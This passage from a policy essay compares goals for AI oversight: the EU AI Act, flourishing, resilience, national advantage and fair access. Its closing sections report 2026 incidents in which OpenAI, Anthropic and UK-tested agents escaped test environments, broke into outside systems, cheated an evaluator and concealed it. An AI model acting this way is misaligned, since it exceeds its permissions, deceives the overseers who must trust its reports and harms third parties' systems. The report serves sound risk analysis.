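Defenders of the Act can point to its separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules apply to the model itself, before anyone builds it into a product. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Chun and colleagues report that this figure was a compromise between factions that wanted 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, meet safety and security requirements, and report serious incidents.

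That answers much of the objection, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A laboratory that kept its most capable model for internal work could argue that the duties did not yet apply, even though that model might be the one that most needs watching.

The postponement covers the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models. As a result, in December 2026 the Act requires more of the developer of a frontier model than of a company selling software that ranks job applicants, which is strange for a law that its drafters built around harmful uses. Discrimination and data protection law still bind the company selling the software.

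### Flourishing and shared power

Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, and her co-authors have a deeper complaint about the rights approach. They think privacy, accountability and transparency are worth protecting but do not establish what technology is for. A government guided only by those values would know which harms to prevent but have little basis for deciding what to build.

Allen and colleagues start instead from the view that technology should advance human flourishing, which requires autonomy. To be autonomous, people need protection from interference with their bodies, property, beliefs and speech, and they need to run their own lives and share in governing their community. Because everyone lives under common rules, nobody is fully autonomous without a say in making them, so autonomy requires democracy. Autonomy also has a material basis, so Allen and colleagues want an economy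 that includes people as producers and shares power between workers and owners. They do not think a payment to those whom AI has replaced would be enough.

Allen and colleagues give the example of a court that uses software to help decide who gets bail. If the training data reflect racial bias, the software may repeat it, and a rights regulator would know what to look for. But even if engineers remove the bias, judges may hand over more and more of their judgment to the software, until the public sees little reason to respect the court. The court is then weaker, even though no single defendant has an obvious complaint. Allen and colleagues call this an interaction risk, because it comes from how the software and the court affect each other.

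They suggest that lawmakers overlook such harms because risk frameworks like the EU's AI Act borrow heavily from the rules on medical and behavioural research, which mainly protect the individual subject. Chun and colleagues trace the Act to product safety rules instead. Either origin would help explain why the Act deals better with a faulty decision about one person than with the slow decline of a court.

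The flourishing view leads to public spending as much as to regulation. Governments would invest in research for public benefit, skilled staff and democratic institutions. Existing agencies would deal with present harms while a new body tracked emerging capabilities. Allen and colleagues therefore regard the dispute over whether to prioritise present harms or future catastrophe as an organisational problem rather than a deep philosophical one. They are partly right, since a government can employ two teams. But it still has to decide how much money each team gets and what to do when one wants to release a model that the other wants to hold back.

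The obvious objection is that "flourishing" is too broad to guide anyone. Executive Order 14179 also names human flourishing, but as a reason for American AI dominance, which has little in common with what Allen and colleagues propose. As with dominance, it would be hard to tell when an agency had failed. Liberals may also object that the state has no business telling people what a good life is. Allen and colleagues can answer that objection fairly well, because they define flourishing largely through people's power to choose for themselves. They answer the charge of vagueness less well, although a drafter could use their more specific propositions about democracy and economic power.

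Those propositions would be hard to put in a worldwide treaty, as the paper partly concedes when it calls the one about democracy problematic for non-democratic societies. The stated aims of China's 2023 rules on generative AI include protecting citizens' legitimate rights and interests, but the rules also forbid content that harms the national image or undermines social stability. A goal of preventing harm in public debate needs to specify whose harm counts, or a government can use it to protect itself from its critics.

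### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer strengthening society to restricting AI. They see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. If they are right, the most important risks come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. These risks include entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press.

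They borrow a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society acts beforehand so that a shock is less likely to cause damage, and so that any damage is smaller. Their policies fall into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
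- direct defences, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, through competition, open models and several regulators in place of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups of policies to help however AI develops, but the benefit of the fourth is less certain. They acknowledge that open models and wide access could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

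They oppose restricting development for both practical and political reasons. Nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, is hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. It also concentrates AI in a few hands, which creates single points of failure. Politically, they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as predictions of AI catastrophe.

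In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of the risks. He thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary rules, including limits on what companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They propose that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features.

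Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Governments did not ban these tools. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly focus on the steps an attacker must take after consulting an AI, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

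The security example is encouraging, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough and that teenagers could bring down large websites. Applying the example to AI also assumes that society gets a chance to recover. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their premises, including the idea that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first aligning them.

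Narayanan and Kapoor think an unrecoverable failure is unlikely, partly because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that took its orders too literally would fail early, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against relying on this, because agents that nobody had trusted with access to the company's infrastructure broke into it during testing. But the attack was far from a catastrophe. Narayanan (2026) has since added, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that he thinks the whole framework holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up their own development. OpenAI's chief scientist expects a move in that direction, so the two camps may disagree more about how soon such a break could come than about what to do after it.

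Governments have also done little to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American record underwhelming. A restriction may need only one decision by the president, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They concede that the federal government is not known for being good at this, and warn that if the government does not improve, it may have to fall back on the harsher measures they oppose.

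Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. Unless the law makes developers contribute, taxpayers and potential victims will bear much of the cost of risks that companies created.

It is also unclear how much resilience would help a job applicant whom software has wrongly rejected. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, and transparency rules could help expose a biased tool. But the applicant would still need a legal right to challenge the decision, and an authority with the power to make the company change its software.

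## The case for growth and national advantage

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread widely because they think society can learn to absorb most of the harm it does. People who put growth and national advantage first also want AI to spread, but they worry more about what a country loses if AI spreads slowly. They want oversight to help companies build AI, help everyone else adopt it, and keep the country ahead of its rivals. They think a restriction has to be worth the delay it causes.

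### What delay costs

Supporters of this goal expect large gains in health, income and security. Software that finds tumours earlier or halves the time it takes to design a bridge makes people better off even if another country has better software. On security, Pachocki argues that defenders will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure.

If the gains from AI are large, delaying it can harm many people. Suppose a program that reads hospital scans would prevent a thousand deaths a year, and a government takes six months to approve it. About five hundred people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody holds a hearing about these deaths, because the families don't know that the program would have helped. If the government approves a bad program, however, the victims can be identified and may sue. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires, and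 a stated goal of speed gives them a reason to act faster.

This is a good argument about scan readers, although the six months are needed to check that the program works. It is weaker for frontier models, because a six-month delay would lose only six months of benefits, while an irreversible failure could prevent all the later benefits too.

Supporters also think that rules written early lock in mistakes. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangle it", eWeek reported. The EU's AI Act is some evidence for this view, since its definition of a serious incident is a poor fit for attacks by AI agents and legislators had to postpone its duties for high-risk systems.

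Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, described an alternative in MeriTalk's *U.S. pushing performance-based AI regulations abroad*. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the company. For example, a regulator could require that a hiring tool treat equally qualified men and women alike, however its maker built it. Such a rule should stay useful longer than a list of required documents. But somebody has to measure the result, so this approach still requires oversight, though of a different kind.

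Waiting can also entrench mistakes. By the time a legislature is ready to act, a hundred firms may have bought a biased hiring tool, and its maker will have money to lobby against changing the law. The argument against early rules is strongest for technical details and much weaker for basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. That duty still holds up, even though the AI Act's definition has aged badly.

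### The race argument

Supporters of human control and supporters of national advantage both observe that nobody wants to slow down alone. The first group concludes that an outside body should slow everyone down. The second group doubts that any such body could force a determined rival to comply, and concludes that their own country should stay ahead, because a rival that did not slow down would set the terms for everyone else.

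Some of those terms would be military, but many would be commercial. A country that runs its hospitals and ports on one supplier's chips and models will find it expensive to switch, and will end up following that supplier's technical formats and security rules. The Washington think tank CSIS describes American strategy in much this way in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It says the administration wants to set standards in practice by spreading American technology, without negotiating them in an international body. According to MeriTalk, US officials warned that Chinese values would threaten national security if they became the leading influence on AI.

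Growth and a lead over rivals can conflict. Selling the best AI chips to every buyer would raise a country's income but also help its rivals catch up.

### What American officials have said since 2025

In July 2025, six months after Executive Order 14179 made AI dominance the goal, the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race". Two weeks later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the plan to ministers in South Korea as a national effort to "remain the leader in pioneering AI" and become "the global partner of choice" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

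By 2026, US officials preferred the word "opportunity" when speaking about AI to foreign audiences. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In June, the State Department held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, unveiled the Declaration on AI Opportunity there and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

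The declaration's formal title is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to work together on energy, minerals, data centres and venture capital. They commit to very little, since nearly every sentence states what they "aim", "seek" or "aspire" to do. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 35 countries and regions signed.

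The joint statement gives its goal as "mutual prosperity" and does not use the word "dominance". Yet the July 2025 executive order on AI exports, as CSIS summarises it, treats worldwide adoption of American technology as a way to maintain American dominance. A partner country could reasonably ask which goal it has signed up to. That question became more pressing in August 2026, when *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc 2026) reported on a draft US letter warning signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

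Kratsios stated the American position most bluntly on September 23, 2026, at the UN Security Council meeting where Bengio also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that people could lose control of the future to AI. Kratsios said that worries about losing control of AI did not justify a pause in developing it, or new international bodies to hold it back (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

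Kratsios also gave a democratic reason. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* that he said the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. A government could accept this objection to global rules and still regulate AI strictly at home. The objection to a pause is a separate one that depends on the race to lead in AI. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

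### Growth as a goal outside the United States

Many governments put growth first without hoping to dominate other countries. The stated purpose of Japan's 2025 AI law is to promote AI research, development and use in order to improve people's lives and develop the national economy soundly. The law also makes the international competitiveness of Japanese industry one of its principles, but it sets no penalties for companies that ignore it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Chile, Greece and Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026. None of the three is likely to build the world's best AI, but all could gain from adopting AI early.

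Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. The 35 signatories of the joint statement endorsed pro-growth rules rather than no rules, so their support does not contradict Gold's description. The European Union joined Pax Silica in June, and the European Commission signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, evidently seeing no contradiction between the two.

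The United States will probably still aim to lead in technology after this administration. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes that aim as a bipartisan consensus. Bean also warns that the strategy will fail if partner countries see no clear benefits, and finds few tangible results so far.

### Whether racing creates the danger

Critics of the race argument think it produces the danger it is meant to prevent. If two countries each skip tests because the other might, both end up with less reliable systems than either wanted. And if people lose control of a system, it matters little which country built it. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that once officials treat American primacy as a national-security imperative, they can oppose any slowing of development as strategically dangerous. On that reasoning, a discovery about the risks of AI would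 hardly matter, because there would still be a rival.

A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of finishing first by *p*, and that finishing first instead of second is worth *B*. Suppose also that racing adds *r* to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the country *C*, whoever won. Then racing pays only if

*p* × *B* > *r* × *C*.

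If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as coming second, a sprint that raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points is a mistake when it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 points, and nobody can measure that added risk so precisely.

Supporters can reasonably reply that *r* is only the *extra* danger. If the rival will race anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one's own country does. If the rival is also more careless, beating it could make *r* negative. But this reply works only if the rival's behaviour is fixed. If each country speeds up because the other does, *r* has to include the risks that the rival takes in response.

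The evidence on China is mixed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, and the two governments have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Accepting oversight is easier than slowing down, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that hold back the leader. Still, it is hard to be sure that a rival would refuse to slow down when nobody has made it an offer.

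The size of the lead also matters. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A lead that large would seem to leave time for some extra testing. Supporters can answer that computing power is only part of a lead, since a rival can find better training methods or steal a model's weights. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to use some of it to be careful. Officials who want to argue that winning the race serves safety should therefore be able to say how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and the American goals contain no such figure.

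Some of them may think *r* is close to zero. CSIS attributes the administration's stance on global governance partly to scepticism about large-scale risks from AI. Someone who shares that scepticism can accept the arithmetic above and still want to race.

### A lead in systems that nobody trusts

Another objection, from within the growth view, is that a lead in AI is worth having only if the systems are reliable and people accept them, which requires some oversight. A hospital gains nothing from a model that invents diagnoses, however advanced it is, and a foreign government will hesitate to build its tax system on software that it thinks another country could switch off.

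Supporters reply that markets provide much of this. Buyers test products, and a company whose AI keeps failing will lose customers. That works when the buyer suffers from the fault and can see it. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by a program did not buy it, and Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI models that attacked it.

American officials concede more of this point than their slogans suggest. In December 2025, Kratsios urged the G7 countries to remove obstacles to AI. *White House official presses allies*, a news report on his appeal, includes a passage, apparently from the same remarks, that says AI's benefits "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation" and that rules protecting the public interest are necessary to earn the trust that fast adoption needs. The *Pax Silica Declaration* also states that "trustworthy systems are essential" to its signatories' security and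 prosperity. Helberg was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to coordinating with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

They have acted on it to some extent. Tanner and colleagues report that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security has "assurance" and "accountability" as two of its four pillars, along with "adoption" and "adaptation".

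The concession has limits. The June executive order lets developers decline to give the government early access, and Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the center will use that access in its evaluations. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, which could discourage companies from setting their own safety limits.

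More importantly, the officials who make this concession value trust mainly because it speeds up adoption. That gives them a reason to deal with faults that frighten customers away, but much less reason to deal with those that customers don't notice or mind. For example, a hiring program that quietly rejects older applicants may still sell well to employers.

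## The case for fair access for all countries

Most governments will never supervise a company that builds frontier models, because no such company is based in their country. Their hospitals, banks and citizens will get AI from abroad and have to deal with its effects. A few countries and companies hold the models, chips and expertise, and everyone else bears risks they did not choose. Supporters of fair access think this is the main failure that oversight should correct.

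At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported both demands and quoted her as saying of the switch that "it has to be a condition of the sale". This condition is reasonable, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large AI company could refuse it and lose little business.

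The United States and China hold about nine-tenths of top AI computing power, leaving about a tenth for the other 191 UN members, according to UN scientific panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Bridgetown summit that power is also moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons".

The concentration of AI development in a few countries is not unfair in itself. Most countries do not build airliners either, and few people think they should. But they belong to the UN's aviation agency, where they help write the safety rules, and any of them can ban an unsafe aircraft from its airspace. Few countries have a comparable say in the rules for AI or a comparable power to keep out unsafe systems.

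The case for fair access is that every country should have both a fair share of AI's benefits and a fair say in its rules. A country can have one without the other. Its people might use cheap foreign chatbots while its government has no say in how they work, or its diplomats might take part in talks in Geneva while nobody at home has a computer that can run the models under discussion.

### Sharing the benefits

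The benefits at issue are mainly computing power, models, and the training to use them. Governments care about these a great deal. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This need not mean that governments worry less about safety, since a ministry with nobody who can test a model can do little about its safety.

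The Bridgetown summit, co-hosted by Barbados and the UN, combined the two concerns. Its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing.

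Small countries would want to share GPUs because it saves them money. Suppose ten countries each need a thousand GPUs for one month in ten, perhaps to adapt a medical model to local records. If each buys its own, together they pay for ten thousand GPUs that sit idle nine-tenths of the time, whereas one thousand would be enough if they took turns.

Sharing has drawbacks too. The countries may all want the processors in the same month, and the government that hosts them could cut the others off in a dispute. The chips would still come from a foreign supplier. "Basic" is also vague, since a pool large enough to test a hospital's software would be far too small to train a frontier model. Tanner and colleagues estimate that about 2.2 billion people are still offline, and they would gain little from a regional data centre until they had internet access.

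Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At Bridgetown he cited a new brief from the UN panel on AI use in less common languages. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, and countries can find these faults by running their own tests. This is probably the best reason to include benefits in a goal for oversight rather than leave them to development aid. Testers in California are unlikely to find a fault that appears only in Haitian Creole, and the people who could find it need processors and training.

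Almost no one opposes sharing the benefits of AI as a general aim. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* noted that its initiatives were voluntary and that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public. It drew broad support partly because it didn't require any country to pay for anything. National parliaments have little reason to pass laws to benefit foreigners, so this goal appears mostly in declarations and UN resolutions, though it could become a term of a treaty.

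### A seat where the rules are made

In 2024, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of the 193 UN member states, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, thinks this figure explains much of the political pressure for change at the UN. However, the figure only measures participation, and a country can take part without having its views considered.

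There has been some progress since then. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, partly to "bridge digital divides", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue's first session as the first international AI forum that brought together all 193 members. In a discussion they held afterwards, some participants saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

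Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at that session had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He was presumably speaking loosely, because every member could have spoken when the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. His figure also measures something different from the Advisory Body's 118, so the lower number does not mean that seven more countries had joined in. The fact that the Geneva meeting took place is better evidence of change.

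Even an open meeting costs money to attend. When a UN committee voted on AI in November, Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the funds for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session. That session, due in New York in May 2027, is the last one the Dialogue's mandate provides for. The Advisory Body's proposals included a scientific panel, a dialogue and a global fund. The panel and the dialogue existed within about a year, but Guterres was still asking for a fund in his last weeks in office.

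In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the Egyptian economist Nawar argues that even a country with no AI industry should want to help write the rules, because it will have to follow somebody's rules anyway. Countries can contribute to the standards now or import them later, when they may "not reflect local priorities". For example, rich countries might agree to test medical software only on records from well-equipped hospitals. A clinic in rural Egypt could then buy software that passed the tests but works badly for its patients.

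Nawar's advice is practical, and it applies whichever bloc writes the standards. It is less clear how much a small country can achieve by following it. If companies build for the American, European and Chinese markets first, a vote at the United Nations will change little unless smaller countries also bargain together as buyers.

### China's version

China makes both parts of the argument. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not a solo performance by one country. At the same event, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) counted 28 new partners for China, mainly from the Global South, presumably leaving out China itself. *Why China's AI vision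 is winning the Global South* (2026), on the state-run site China.org.cn, presents the signing as a profound shift in who governs technology.

China returned to the theme in October at its first Global Governance Forum, in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province. *Xiong'an is turning bold ideas into reality* (Hu and Hu, 2026) reports that Xi's message to the forum called for global governance with "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The "Xiong'an Vision", which China released that month, applies these principles to AI. Mills summarises it as favouring UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation, so that developing countries get equitable access to frontier AI and a voice in its rules.

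Fair access has an advantage over American "dominance" as a stated goal because other countries can share it. The South China Morning Post's *China's vision for global AI governance is inclusive* (2026) drew a similar contrast between China and the United States.

Open models are the most tangible part of the offer. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose 2.8 trillion weights anyone can download. A university in Nairobi can study and adapt such a model without asking an American company, and no foreign supplier can switch it off.

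Running the model requires a whole rack of expensive processors, because even at one byte per weight it takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single GPU can hold. Smaller open models run on modest machines, but they are not at the frontier. Free models and regional pools would therefore be much more useful together than either would be alone. A country that relies on free Chinese models also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them.

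### The vote in the Second Committee

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution on AI that Russia had introduced. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183, the same as for a draft on dust storms that the committee approved in the same batch.

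The draft treats the UN as the place for countries to discuss how AI can help development, leaves military uses aside, and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that one of its 13 paragraphs says human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which the full Assembly was due to consider in December.

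Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said of the vote that its supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them, according to the Russian state media report *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (Sputnik, 2026).

The reasons countries gave for their votes do not fit this very well. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions in that process had begun. The United States objected more substantively that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel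 and the Dialogue.

Earlier votes also suggest that the split was largely about this text and its sponsor. When the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted no (AP 2026). Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the EU countries did not oppose the panel then, but they voted against the Russian draft, which supports it. The March 2024 resolution, which the United States led and more than 120 countries co-sponsored, also called for narrowing the digital divide. The 57 votes against the Russian draft are therefore poor evidence that 57 countries oppose fair access, and the 79 votes in favour do not show that a majority of the world wants Russia or China to define it.

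### Whether wider access spreads danger

Supporters of human control will most likely object that AI which helps a country's doctors may also help its criminals. If a model can find flaws in a bank's software, every additional person with access to the model is a possible attacker.

This is a serious objection to open weights at the frontier, but "access" covers several things. Training officials to test models spreads very little dangerous capability. A shared pool of GPUs spreads more, but its operators can check who is using it and for what. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw a feature. Only publishing a model's weights leaves no one able to restrict its use.

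The same property makes open weights attractive to a poor country, since no supplier or foreign government can take away a model that nobody can recall. But it also leaves small countries less protected from other people's use of these models, which is awkward for supporters of fair access. Even with Mottley's kill switch, her government could stop its own banks from using a downloaded model but could not stop a gang from running a copy abroad.

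People at Bridgetown wanted control of AI as well as fairness. Mottley wanted each country to be able to develop and try out AI "on its own terms", but she also reported that participants backed an international effort to keep people in control of frontier models. Guterres wanted independent evaluation of advanced models as part of a framework that he hoped states would develop within a year. The two goals can coexist if the most dangerous models stay on servers that somebody can supervise while countries widely share processors, training and less capable models. But this leaves the most valuable systems with the companies and countries that already have them. Restricting access therefore strengthens the case for giving poorer countries some say over those systems, because they would need it to accept the arrangement as fair.

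### Fairness as a means of influence

Critics also suspect that large states talk about fairness to gain influence. Mills writes that Beijing is exploiting the gap in representation to win support for its preferred model, and Tanner and colleagues think the Shanghai organisation reflects an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". A country that trains its officials in China and builds its services on Chinese models may later find it harder to vote against China. A UN-centred system would also give a voice to governments but not necessarily to their citizens, as North Korea's support for a text on human rights illustrates.

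Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times before planned US-Chinese talks on AI, argued that Washington wants global rules that lock other nations into permanent disadvantage, whereas China wants only a fairer voice. It is hard to believe that any great power wants only that, but American offers deserve the same suspicion. After the Pax Silica summit in June, the State Department invited bids for agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each to build a platform that speeds up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports. The platform may well benefit Panama, but it will also benefit American supply chains.

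Writers and officials in the Global South mostly reply instead that their countries have interests of their own. Cuba, which is closer to Moscow than to Washington, told the Second Committee that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules. Nawar welcomes the stronger voice that the New Delhi summit gave the Global South but does not ask readers to side with a major power. He expects several regulatory blocs and wants governments to define their own negotiating positions early. Kazakhstan seems to have done something like this, since it joined Pax Silica in June and signed China's agreement in July. The draft American letter warning countries not to belong to both suggests that this freedom may not last.

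A free model or training course can be useful even if the giver's motive is selfish, but the help may stop once it no longer serves the giver. Smaller countries can test for this by asking for help that brings the giver little control, such as money for GPUs in a regional pool that the users run themselves.

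## How large the danger is and what rules cost

People who want much the same future can still choose different goals for oversight because they disagree about how likely advanced AI is to do serious and lasting damage, and about how much money and time the rules to prevent it would take. Even a government bent on winning the race should adopt inexpensive rules if the danger is large, and even a cautious government should hesitate over expensive rules against a tiny danger. Researchers learned a good deal about the danger in 2026 and much less about what the rules would cost.

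### What the agents did

The Hugging Face attack is probably the best documented incident of the year. OpenAI disclosed it in July. The company was testing the capabilities of two models when the attack happened, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026). Hugging Face made its own disclosures, and METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated independently.

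The UN's scientific panel drew on all three accounts in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

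Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on July 30 and later found a fourth. In each one, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. This makes the incidents harder to interpret, because Claude was supposed to attack simulated targets in the test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as poor operational security.

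The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, produced a case without that ambiguity. Its testers deliberately gave the agents internet access, and the agents went beyond what they were allowed to do. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents involving real external systems. The tests were permissive, and at least the Anthropic model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that the agents also showed signs of deceiving people.

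The companies concerned and a government institute have confirmed that such things happen, but it is less clear how often. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After a fourth was discovered another way, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four, with no others of similar or greater severity. But 481 million is too large a denominator for estimating the risk, because a model with no internet connection can't break into outside systems, and the first stage of the wider search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a connection, a hard task and an opportunity to cheat, which must be far smaller.

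The first search missed the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so preparing for outside review helped uncover the incident before the reviewers started.

### A rogue agent or a careless company

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two interpretations of the Hugging Face attack. The default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability.

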